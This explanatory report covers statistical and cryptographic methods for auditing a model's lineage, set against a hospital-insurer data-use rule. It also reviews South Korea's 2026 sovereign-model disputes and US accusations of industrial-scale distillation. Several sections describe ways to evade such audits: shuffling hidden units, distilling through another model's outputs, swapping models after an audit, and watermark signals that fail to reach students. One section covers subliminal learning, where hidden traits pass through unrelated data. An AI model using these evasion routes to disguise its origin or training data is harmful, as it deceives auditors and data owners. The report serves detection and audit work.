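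A proof of training, like a repeated training run, would still pass if D had labelled the claims, because every equation would hold for C′. The auditor could also demand proofs for the scripts that turned the claims export into training data, but those proofs wouldn't show how D's scores got into the claims system.

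## Testing a model's weights and outputs for ancestry

Re-runs, hardware reports and cryptographic proofs all check a lineage that the insurer has declared. An auditor can also compare P with its suspected ancestors without relying on that declaration. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so P should still resemble the model it started from, and a statistical test can check whether the resemblance is too strong to be a coincidence. The auditor learns most from P's weights, less from the probabilities P gives to possible next tokens, and least from its text alone. Many of these tests also need a copy of D, so the hospital's contract should require the software firm to supply one.

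### Comparing two sets of weights

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, the innocent explanation that the auditor tries to rule out. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test the null hypothesis that two models are independent, which holds if their training began from separately drawn random weights. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

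To calculate a p-value, the auditor has to know how similar independent models usually are. Zhu and colleagues get this from a symmetry in the models. Reordering the thousands of hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model does. The units start with random weights in no particular order, and standard training methods treat them all alike, so shuffling B's units gives a copy of B that training was just as likely to produce as B itself.

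The auditor measures the similarity between P and B, then shuffles B's units 99 times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If P and B are independent, the original order has a one in 100 chance of scoring highest, so the p-value is 0.01 when it does. This p-value is exact regardless of what data either developer used.

A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units appear in the same order in both models. With five units there are 120 possible orders, so independent models would match perfectly one time in 120. Real layers have thousands of units, so even a partial match can be nearly impossible to get by chance.

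Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same seven-billion-weight Llama architecture. The faster tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its base model, Llama 2. That is over 2,000 times as many tokens as in P's whole run. The tests also did not flag two models as related when they had trained on the same data from different random starting weights.

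The guarantee requires only that one of the two models was trained in the ordinary way, so the auditor can rely on B's publisher instead of the insurer. But the insurer could hide the relationship by shuffling P's hidden units after training, which takes almost no computing power and leaves P's answers unchanged.

### Altered architectures and borrowed parts

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test to withstand this trick. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers computed with separate sets of weights, so anyone who moves a unit has to move both sets together. The auditor runs the same text through both models and matches their units twice, once using the first number and once using the second. The two matchings agree in related models, even after a shuffle, but should agree only by chance in independent ones.

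This test also works on models with different numbers of layers or units. Its p-values aren't provably exact, but for the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. To imitate a determined attempt to evade the test, Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and replaced the hidden units of one layer at a time with a wider set trained from scratch to do the same job. The test still detected the relationship for each of the 32 layers.

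An auditor can also compare individual layers to find borrowed parts. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which layers it had probably kept. They also found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B probably shares some weights with Mistral 7B, although the two have different architectures. The hospital's rule covers any model built from D's components, so a single borrowed layer would break it.

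However, these tests can't distinguish a model's parent from its sibling. P and D both come from B under the declared lineage, so an honest insurer should expect a tiny p-value for P and D. The tests also count a student as independent of its teacher when the two started from different random weights, even if the student learned entirely from the teacher's outputs.

### Error rates of newer fingerprints

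A model fingerprint is a compact summary of a model's weights or internal activity that should survive fine-tuning. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six kinds on 56 models from seven families. They called two models related if a similarity score reached 0.5:

| Fingerprint | What it compares | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs cleared |
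|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Products of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal activity | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

There were 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, or slightly fewer for PCS, which can't compare certain compressed models. REEF labelled every unrelated pair as related, partly because models trained on similar text develop similar internal activity. Its formula also exaggerates similarity when there are few test texts. With 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 under this formula and 0.001 under a corrected one. A higher cut-off would reduce these errors, but REEF's scores for related and unrelated pairs overlap even after the correction.

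TrFP, the team's own method, runs 200 secret test texts through a model and records how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved overall. Shuffling the hidden units doesn't affect these measurements. TrFP made no errors in 672 pairs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%, and perhaps higher because the pairs come from only seven families.

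The benchmark counts every pair within a family as related, including siblings, so a perfect score doesn't help the auditor decide whether P came from D or only shares B with it.

### Separating P from D when both come from B

Here are three weights from each model, with P made in two different ways:

```
                                  Weights                Change from B
B                            5.00  −3.00  2.00
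D                            4.98  −3.00  2.03      −0.02   0.00   0.03
P, if trained from B         5.01  −3.02  2.00       0.01  −0.02   0.00
P, if trained from D         4.99  −3.02  2.03      −0.01  −0.02   0.03
```

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Both versions of P score above 0.9999 against D, because nearly all of each weight comes from B. Comparing only the changes from B separates the two versions, with a score of −0.25 for the one that started from B and 0.82 for the one that started from D.

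Real models have the same problem. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports that four similarity measures all gave at least 0.997 to pairs with a shared base. The paper's own measure, which compares the main directions in each weight matrix, is more sensitive. It gave 0.976 when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 10% of a small dataset and 0.889 when it was fine-tuned on all of it. This shows how far a model has moved from its base, but the auditor also needs to know whether P moved towards D.

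The declared use of LoRA allows another check. LoRA matrices 16 wide can only produce a change of rank 16 or less, so every column of the change is a mixture of the same 16 columns. The auditor can subtract B's weights from P's and calculate the rank of the difference, allowing for rounding. If P started from D, the change from B would normally have a higher rank, while the change from D would have a rank of 16. The check doesn't work if D was itself a narrow LoRA model, and an insurer could also defeat it by discarding the smaller parts of the change to reduce its rank.

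P could move towards D for an innocent reason, since hospital records and insurance claims both mention diagnoses and drugs. To allow for this, the auditor can train 19 control models from B on C, using the declared code and different random seeds. If P's change resembles D's more than any control's does, the p-value is 0.05. At 18 hours each, the controls would take about two weeks on one machine. Re-running P's training exactly takes less computing and is more conclusive, so this comparison is mainly useful when the insurer didn't use repeatable settings. The error rates of the published fingerprints don't apply to this comparison, because those fingerprints compare whole models.

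### Comparing answers

If the insurer withholds P's weights but allows queries, the auditor can compare P's answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the tested model and its suspected parent the same random prompts and count how often they produce the same next token. They then compare the tested model with other models as controls. To be identified as the parent, the suspected model has to agree with the tested model significantly more often than every control does.

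Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 prompts and uses three controls: B itself, B fine-tuned on public medical text, and B fine-tuned on another insurer's claims.

```
                           Agreement with P    p-value    Limit
D                                62%
B                                58%           0.0008     0.025
B + public medical text          59%           0.009      0.050
B + other claims                 57%           0.00004    0.017
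```

Each p-value is the probability that a gap at least this large would arise by chance if P agreed with D no more than with that control. The limits come from the Holm–Bonferroni method, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the three comparisons at 5% or less. The limit is 0.05 ÷ 3 for the smallest p-value, 0.05 ÷ 2 for the next and 0.05 for the largest. All three p-values are below their limits, so the auditor would conclude that P is closer to D than to any control.

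Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models with up to four billion weights. It found 80% to 90% of the true parent–child pairs, but 5% to 10% of the pairs it flagged were wrong, even with a 5% limit on chance errors. That limit doesn't cover errors from poorly chosen controls. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independent medical diagnosis models may give very similar answers because of their subject, so the auditor needs controls that have also learned medicine. They did not design the method to catch a developer who deliberately disguises a model.

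The auditor can also use this test to check which model serves customers. If the insurer's live service runs P with the same settings, its outputs should agree with those of the audited copy on nearly every prompt. The test works only if the service accepts arbitrary text, and a pricing system may accept only application forms.

### The order of another model's training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of ancestry on the way memorised examples fade as training continues. If one model descends from another, it should still predict examples from late in its ancestor's training slightly better than earlier ones.

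The tester takes a random sample of the ancestor's training texts, measures how well the suspect model predicts each one, and checks whether texts seen later in the ancestor's training score higher. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an independent model's scores can correlate with that order only by chance, which makes the p-values exact. Subtracting an unrelated reference model's scores removes much of the variation between easy and hard texts. This cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

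Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training orders. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for each Pythia model and five million for each OLMo model. The test gave p-values of about one in 100 million or less for all but six models. It also showed that one widely used Pythia model, documented as trained on a dataset without duplicates, was almost certainly trained on the one with duplicates.

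The test suits the hospital's case because a shared base model does not affect it. The software firm put H in random order when it trained D, long after B was finished. A model that started from D may therefore carry a trace of that order, but a model trained from B on C cannot, however closely it resembles D. The auditor needs H, the order in which D trained on it, and P's token probabilities, and can use B as the reference model. If P returns only text, the auditor can estimate the probabilities from its answers.

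The firm must publish a commitment to the order before it sees P. Otherwise it could frame the insurer by sorting the records by how well P predicts them and claiming that this was D's training order.

H may also be too small. Kuditipudi and colleagues typically measured correlations of 0.001 to 0.1 between order and score. With 50,000 hospital records, a p-value of one in 1,000 requires a correlation of about 0.014. They studied the order of pretraining data, so the auditor should first check that the effect appears in known descendants of D.

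### Detecting distillation

If D labelled the insurer's claims, P inherited none of D's weights. Researchers have developed several tests for distillation, mostly for student models trained on a teacher model's written reasoning.

In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) fine-tuned 50 models on a teacher's reasoning (distilled) and 50 on ordinary reference answers (independent), then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. On a single question, a distilled model scored higher than an independent one only 64% to 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Combining all 500 scores for each model separated the two groups perfectly, because a small advantage repeated over many questions adds up while random variation largely cancels out.

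This result holds only if the auditor knows which questions the suspect trained on and trains the comparison models in the same way as the suspect. With 50 independent comparison models, the p-value can't go below 1 in 51.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, don't need the original questions. They measure how much better a student predicts a candidate teacher's outputs than an earlier checkpoint of the student does. For P, the earlier checkpoint would be B:

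```
score = loss of B on D's outputs − loss of P on D's outputs
```

Rawat and colleagues took the candidate with the highest score as the likely teacher, and this method picked the right one from ten candidates for all seven public models they tested. Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher was harder. In 19 trials with the true teacher removed, they never wrongly named a teacher when they set the cut-off using other students of the same teachers, but did so five times when they set it without any students of that teacher.

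*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a method that needs only text. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and compares how often short patterns such as "adjective, noun, verb" occur. It correctly traced 12 public models to DeepSeek R1, although other developers had trained them further after the distillation. In separate tests on 38 newly distilled students, it identified the teacher of 33, and it named no other model when the true teacher was missing from the candidates. It did much worse when the candidates were closely related, as B and D are.

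The owner of a teacher model can also hide a statistical signal in the model's outputs and look for it in suspected students. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on students trained with up to 1,000 queries to the teacher. The signals did not consistently appear in the trained students. One method often left no detectable signal, and another sometimes gave a weaker reading for students of the marked teacher than for students of the unmarked one.

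D's risk scores would be especially hard to trace because they contain no reasoning or sentences. When Rawat and colleagues used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning, their tracing accuracy fell to zero. An auditor could instead look for D's characteristic mistakes. If D greatly overestimates the risk of one harmless condition, and P does the same while control models trained on clean claims don't, the insurer would need to explain why P shares the error.

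### Looking for hospital records in P

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular record. The auditor measures P's loss on a hospital record, and an unusually low loss suggests that P trained on it. Comparing P's loss with B's helps account for records that are easy for any model to predict.

For a single record, this is weak evidence. Chen and Du's single-question scores, a similar measurement, detected fewer than 10% of the distilled models at a 5% false alarm rate. Later training can overwrite what P learned from a record. A low loss may also have an innocent cause, such as a patient having sent the insurer a bill describing the same treatment.

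The hospital can prepare a stronger test before it shares any data by choosing some patients at random, leaving their records out of H, and keeping those records private. If P later predicts the records in H better than the ones held back, easy wording and customers' bills are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should affect both groups about equally. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, called dataset inference, and note that it works only while the held-back set stays private. A developer who obtained that set could train on it too and remove the difference.

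Marker records, also called canaries, rule out the innocent explanation. The hospital invents some patients and adds their records to H. For each one, it writes 100 versions of an unusual but harmless phrase, puts one at random into the record, and publishes a commitment to its choice. The auditor later checks which version P assigns the highest probability. For a model that has never had contact with H, this would be the right version 1% of the time. With ten invented patients, such a model would get three or more right only about once in 8,800 tries. The insurer receives no bills for invented patients, so the phrases can't have reached it that way.

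A positive result would show that P had trained on H or descended from a model that had, and either would break the rule. But P may not memorize a phrase that appeared only once, so the hospital should repeat each marker in several records. It also has to make sure that D doesn't learn false medical patterns from the invented patients. Markers would not reveal an insurer that used only a part of H that contained none of them, and they would probably not pass into P if it trained on D's risk scores.

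### False alarms and negative results

An auditor who runs seven independent tests on a model whose lineage was reported honestly, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor should therefore choose the tests and limits before seeing P, report every result, and apply a correction such as Holm–Bonferroni to the whole set.

A p-value is also not the probability that the insurer is innocent. Suppose ten insurers in 1,000 break the rule, and a test catches nine of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would also flag about ten of the 990 innocent insurers, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent. A test that can reach a p-value of one in a million, such as the one based on training order, largely avoids this problem. A test that compares P with only 19 or 50 control models can't produce a p-value that low, so a positive result from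 it should lead to a fuller investigation before any verdict.

A negative result can mean that P is unrelated to D or that the test was too weak. Kuditipudi and colleagues largely failed to detect some Pythia descendants, three of which had lost much of their ability to predict text. Heavy modification can therefore hide ancestry, but it can also make the model worse. Jang and colleagues state that "non-detection does not establish non-use". They found that further fine-tuning could make a teacher impossible to identify with the methods they tried.

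The auditor can estimate how strong the evidence from a negative result is by deliberately breaking the rule in a sealed test. They train 20 models that start from D and another 20 on claims that D has labelled, then run every test on them. If a test catches 19 of the first group and two of the second, a negative result for P on that test is fairly good evidence that P didn't start from D, but almost no evidence about whether it was trained on D's labels. These detection rates apply only to violations like the ones the auditor tried, and an insurer may have used D in some other way.

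## South Korea's 2026 test of models trained from scratch

In January 2026, South Korea's science ministry had to rule on the lineage of large AI models, with public funding at stake. Critics had accused two companies, Upstage and Naver Cloud, of building on Chinese models, citing similarities in the weights. The accusation against Upstage failed within days, but the other led the ministry to disqualify Naver Cloud.

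### The project and its definition of "from scratch"

The government announced its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. It wanted models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign company, with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Fifteen groups of companies applied. In August, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose the five led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. The ministry planned to evaluate them every six months, drop the weakest and give the others more support.

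*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the total budget at about $350 million. For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 NVIDIA H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams. It also gave each team about $2 million to buy data.

The project notice set the basic criterion before either dispute began. It required a Korean model whose developer "carries out everything from model design to pre-training", as Digital Today quotes it, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models.

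The criterion was less clear for a model's parts. A model that accepts pictures usually has a vision encoder, a separate network that turns an image into numbers the language model can use. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports that the detailed guidelines focused on the main model. They required random starting weights and a traceable training history, but did not specify how far a team could rely on outside encoders. According to Kan and colleagues, the government decided only after the models were submitted that teams could copy foreign designs but had to train even auxiliary parts from fresh weights.

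### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. KoreaTechDesk reports that Ko found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters. Sionic AI's later analysis gives Ko's original figure as 0.99.

LayerNorm, or layer normalisation, keeps the numbers passing through a model within a stable range and then multiplies each by a learned weight. Developers usually set all these weights to 1 before training. Training changes them, but they tend to stay positive and fairly close together. Two lists of similar positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even when their patterns are unrelated:

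```
                  Weights                  Minus the mean of 0.5
Model 1    0.6   0.4   0.6   0.4        0.1   −0.1    0.1   −0.1
Model 2    0.6   0.6   0.4   0.4        0.1    0.1   −0.1   −0.1

Cosine similarity of the weights:    1.00 ÷ 1.04 = 0.96
After subtracting the mean:          0.00 ÷ 0.04 = 0
```

Each division divides the sum of the products of matching entries by the product of the two lists' lengths. Knowing which weights are high in model 1 does not help predict which are high in model 2, yet the lists score 96%. If model 2 had the opposite pattern, low wherever model 1 is high, the lists would still score 92%.

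For two unrelated lists with the same mean and the same spread (standard deviation), the cosine similarity is

```
mean² / (mean² + spread²)
```

A spread of 18% of the mean is enough to give a cosine similarity of 96.8%. The Pearson correlation removes this effect by subtracting each list's mean before comparing them. Sionic AI accepted in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* that a shared average can inflate cosine similarity, and that a score of 0.99 needs to be compared with the scores of other pairs of models.

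Ko's comparison also covered very little of the model. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 102.6 billion weights in 48 layers. Assuming the usual two normalisations per layer, each with 4,096 weights, LayerNorm accounts for about 393,000 weights, or 0.0004% of the total. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, cited the same percentage and said it showed that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. It didn't show this, because Ko hadn't compared the other weights. Both models were public, so anyone could have compared them with a formal independence test.

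### What Upstage showed

On 2 January, Upstage invited about 70 people from industry and government to its office in Seoul, and about 2,000 more watched online. According to Digital Today, the company disclosed training logs and checkpoints. It also answered a claim that it had copied the other model's tokenizer. Solar Open's tokenizer has 196,000 entries and shares about 80,000 of them, or 41%, with the other model's. Upstage said tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. This comparison is evidence about the tokenizer but not the weights.

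KoreaTechDesk reports that Upstage also showed Pearson correlations, which it said revealed no shared learning pattern, and loss curves that started high and fell gradually. A model with random weights assigns roughly equal probability to each of Solar Open's 196,608 possible tokens, which gives a loss of about 12.2. A model already trained on language would normally start much lower. A high start alone would not rule out reuse, because attaching a new tokenizer to GLM's trained layers could also have produced one, but the loss would then probably have fallen much faster.

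A series of checkpoints is harder to fake than a log. If Upstage had started from random weights and secretly switched to GLM's later, the weights would have changed hugely between two consecutive checkpoints.

Repeating part of the training would have been a stronger check. Upstage had 480 NVIDIA B200 chips and about three months for the run, so repeating 1% of it on the same chips would take about 22 hours. Press accounts describe people examining the records, but not repeating any of the training.

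Ko apologised the next day and, Lee reports, accepted that LayerNorm similarity alone could not support the conclusion. As part of the first evaluation, the ministry's panel of ten outside experts also read every team's technical report and training logs. Officials said in a briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), that all the teams except Naver Cloud had designed their own models and trained their own weights.

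Solar Open resembles GLM in design. Upstage's report says the team kept close to the proven designs of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Like those models, Solar Open sends each token through only a few of its specialised subnetworks, eight chosen from 128 plus one that every token uses. The ministry's criterion allowed this similarity in design. The experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other work, but the ministry treated that as an ethical shortcoming, not a reason to disqualify them.

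### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder

Days after the Upstage session, developers examined the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think. They found that its weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98% with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen models. A shared average, the innocent explanation that had cleared Upstage, cannot account for the Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's average. Two unrelated lists of a million weights would normally have a correlation within 0.2 percentage points of zero.

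Naver Cloud admitted the encoder came from Qwen. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said it had developed the "brain", the part that handles language and reasoning, entirely in-house. It also said that large technology companies commonly reuse standard encoders and that it had its own image-processing technology.

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. On scores alone, it would have dropped only NC AI, but it also disqualified Naver Cloud, whose technical report said the team had used an open model's weights unchanged in its video and audio encoders. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an open model should "completely reset the weights and rebuild them" with its own data, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The newspaper reports that the encoders carried no licensing restrictions, so their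 origin was enough to disqualify the model.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning the encoder would have changed the outcome for Naver Cloud. Officials told reporters that the problem was weights left "in a frozen state", which suggests that further training might have helped, but Ryu's wording requires a fresh start. Naver Cloud's public statement, unlike its technical report, said that it had done some additional training. An exact copy of the encoder would match 100%, so the 99.51% could reflect a little training or a comparison with a slightly different version. The hospital's rule avoids this problem because clause 2 counts any component from a model that descends from H, whether or not the insurer trained it further.

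Naver Cloud later told the ministry that it had its own encoders and that Qwen's made up only a small part of the system. The ministry disregarded this explanation because it came too late, and said the company had never asked in advance whether it could use an outside encoder. Naver Cloud accepted the decision and did not reapply. The dispute gives the hospital a reason to let the insurer submit doubtful components for a written ruling before training starts.

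Korean academics disagreed about whether the criterion made sense. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that the right to modify and run a model independently mattered more than training it from scratch. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought that a model for important national infrastructure should not carry a risk of dependence on foreign technology, but he also wanted the government to define independence more precisely. Kyung-jeon Lee's objection has some merit because the government wanted control, and a permissive licence can provide much of it. Such a licence would not help the insurer, since the hospital objects to any use of its records to set prices.

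### The second and third rounds

In January, officials promised to clarify the criterion and said they might award points for how much of the training a team had done itself. A startup called Motif Technologies took the vacant place. Digital Today reports that the second round began before the ministry had published the details, and that one participant therefore found it hard to plan the model's development.

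The ministry says it later agreed the evaluation criteria with all four teams and announced them in advance, without objections (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*). ("Dokpamo" is the project's Korean nickname.) In August, ten outside experts spent about five days reviewing documents and questioning the teams. They also checked each model against a "minimum standard for originality" (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*). Kim's report doesn't say whether a fine-tuned foreign encoder would meet that standard. The scoring categories gave no separate points for how much training a team had done itself.

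This time, no team lost its place over lineage. The ministry dropped Motif for its total score of 65.8, although Motif had done best of the four on an international benchmark. Each of the three remaining teams was due to receive about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of the year, support worth 40 billion won.

In September, the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). By October the third stage was going ahead, with two finalists due in February 2027. The government also planned a separate programme for more advanced models from March, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). Officials had discussed changing the benchmarks and scoring for the third stage, but not how experts would check lineage.

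### Reused weights and hidden data

Developers could identify Naver Cloud's encoder because Qwen's weights, unlike D's, are public. Upstage could answer its accuser within a day because it had kept its checkpoints.

The ministry ruled on reused weights, not on whether other models had contributed training data. Upstage trained Solar Open on about 20 trillion tokens, 4.5 trillion of them synthetic, and its report says that machine learning models helped produce the synthetic tokens. If a foreign model wrote, scored or selected any of that data, Solar Open would descend from it under the hospital's rule, even though it counted as trained from scratch under the ministry's criterion.

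A dispute over data arose in the second round. Seo (2026), in a Korean article for the news site iNews24, reports claims that AfterQuery, an American data company, had approached teams with training data meant to raise their scores on particular benchmarks. Seo doesn't report that any team accepted. The ministry said that Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the main benchmark, had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or of training too narrowly for the test. People in the industry objected that the firm saw only the models' answers, which can't show what data the teams had used.

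Hospital records in a model's training data would be just as hard to find. If a team had started from random weights and mixed them into its training data, the loss would still have started high and fallen gradually, and a comparison with every public model would have found no reused weights.

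## How a restriction can be evaded and which evidence would show it

An insurer could evade the hospital's rule in ways that are harder to detect than Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder. It could train P on undeclared data, start from an undeclared parent model, or train P on another model's outputs. It could also train a separate model at a site the auditor doesn't know about, give P hospital records when it prices a policy, or switch to a different model after the audit.

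The table shows which of the insurer's claims each route makes false and whether each kind of evidence would expose it:

| Route | False claim | Signed records | Full re-run or proof of training | Enclave report | Tests on the model | Usage logs and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data | The insurer did not train P on H | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Undeclared parent | P does not descend from D | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
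| Another model's outputs | P does not descend from D | Rarely | No | No | Rarely | Best chance |
| Training at an undeclared site | P answers customers | No | No | Only if every price needs one | If the auditor can query the live service | Sometimes |
| Restricted documents at use | None of the five | No | No | Only if every price needs one | No | Often |
| Different model after the audit | P answers customers | No | No | Only if every price needs one | Usually | Often |

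A "yes" assumes that nobody forged the enclave's report and that the auditor repeated all of P's training, because re-running only a sample would probably miss a few hospital records. Signed records are weak evidence because the insurer writes them.

Undeclared data and an undeclared parent both change the training run, so an exact re-run reveals either one for a model as small as P. The other four evasion routes happen outside the run.

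### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies broke the American developers' terms of use and sent many requests through intermediaries that hid who was asking. The advisory identifies some of the teacher and student models. For example, according to the advisory, Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

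China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to the Associated Press report *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, sometimes on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry did not address any of the allegations about particular companies.

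Most public evidence of distillation comes from the owners of the teacher models. Lawfare reports that in February 2026 Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges that Chinese labs had with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there was "strong evidence" of distillation by Chinese companies.

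If these accounts are accurate, someone collected a great many outputs. An auditor would need the student model's training records, or tests on that model, to establish which model was trained on them. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models, periods and skills, but no request logs or test results.

The dates in one entry also conflict. The advisory says DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have made a mistake, or they may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. A claim about lineage should name an exact checkpoint and its date, because a product name can cover several models with different ancestors.

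### Catching distillation from the teacher's side

The software firm that owns D is in the same position as Anthropic or Google. If the insurer used the firm's online service to label C, it sent about a million requests, and the firm's logs of those requests would be better evidence than any test on P.

Looking for unusually busy accounts may not be enough, because the average fraudulent account had fewer than 700 exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's figures. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and comparing records across model developers, cloud companies and resellers.

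For more direct evidence, the hospital's contract could require the firm to verify the identity of every customer of D and keep a hash of each record they submit. The auditor would hash the claims in C in the same way and count the matches. Reformatted claims wouldn't match, but several thousand exact matches would be hard for the insurer to explain. This check fails if the insurer has its own copy of D, because the firm would then receive no requests, so the firm also needs a record of everyone who has received D's weights.

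### Does a model trained on D's outputs descend from H?

If the auditor proves that D labelled the claims, the insurer might reply that P was never trained on hospital records and contains none of D's weights. This defence is weak for risk scores, because D's scores reflect what it learned from H about which patients tend to become ill, and the insurer trained P to reproduce those scores.

The harder case is an output that seems unrelated to health, such as claims that D has merely rewritten in plainer English. Research on subliminal learning is relevant here because it studies how a student model picks up a teacher model's preferences from unrelated text, such as number sequences. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the original 2025 experiments worked with GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a Qwen model, but the original team found that teacher and student largely had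 to share a base model.

A toy model with two weights shows why a shared base helps. Its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. The teacher has learned a trait, a high output for the input (0, 1). Each student takes one training step towards the teacher's output of 4 on an unrelated input, (1, 1), with a learning rate of 1/8:

```
                          Weights                   Output for     Output for

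(1, 1)         (0, 1)
Base                      1, 1                      2              1
Teacher                   1, 3                      4              3

Student from the base     1, 1  →  1.5,  1.5        2 → 3          1 → 1.5
Student from elsewhere    4, 1  →  3.75, 0.75       5 → 4.5        1 → 0.75
```

Both students get closer to the teacher on the input they trained on, but only the student that shares the teacher's base model also gets closer on the trait. That student differs from the teacher only in what the teacher learned, so imitating the teacher on almost anything moves it toward the trait. The other student differs for unrelated reasons, and correcting those differences happens to move it away from the trait.

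Experiments on real models disagree about how strict this condition is:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences between an OLMo and a Qwen model and reports no transfer in either direction.
- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that loved cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.
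- Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

A shared base therefore makes transfer much stronger when the student is trained only on text, but it isn't always necessary. In the hospital's case, P and D do share a base, B.

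A preference for cats is very different from medical knowledge. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills can pass between models in the same way. They trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed any that mentioned counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers reached 59.8% accuracy. With a more common form of LoRA, which adapts all of the model's main layers, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on the unmodified model's answers stayed at 26.6%. A student from a different model family barely improved.

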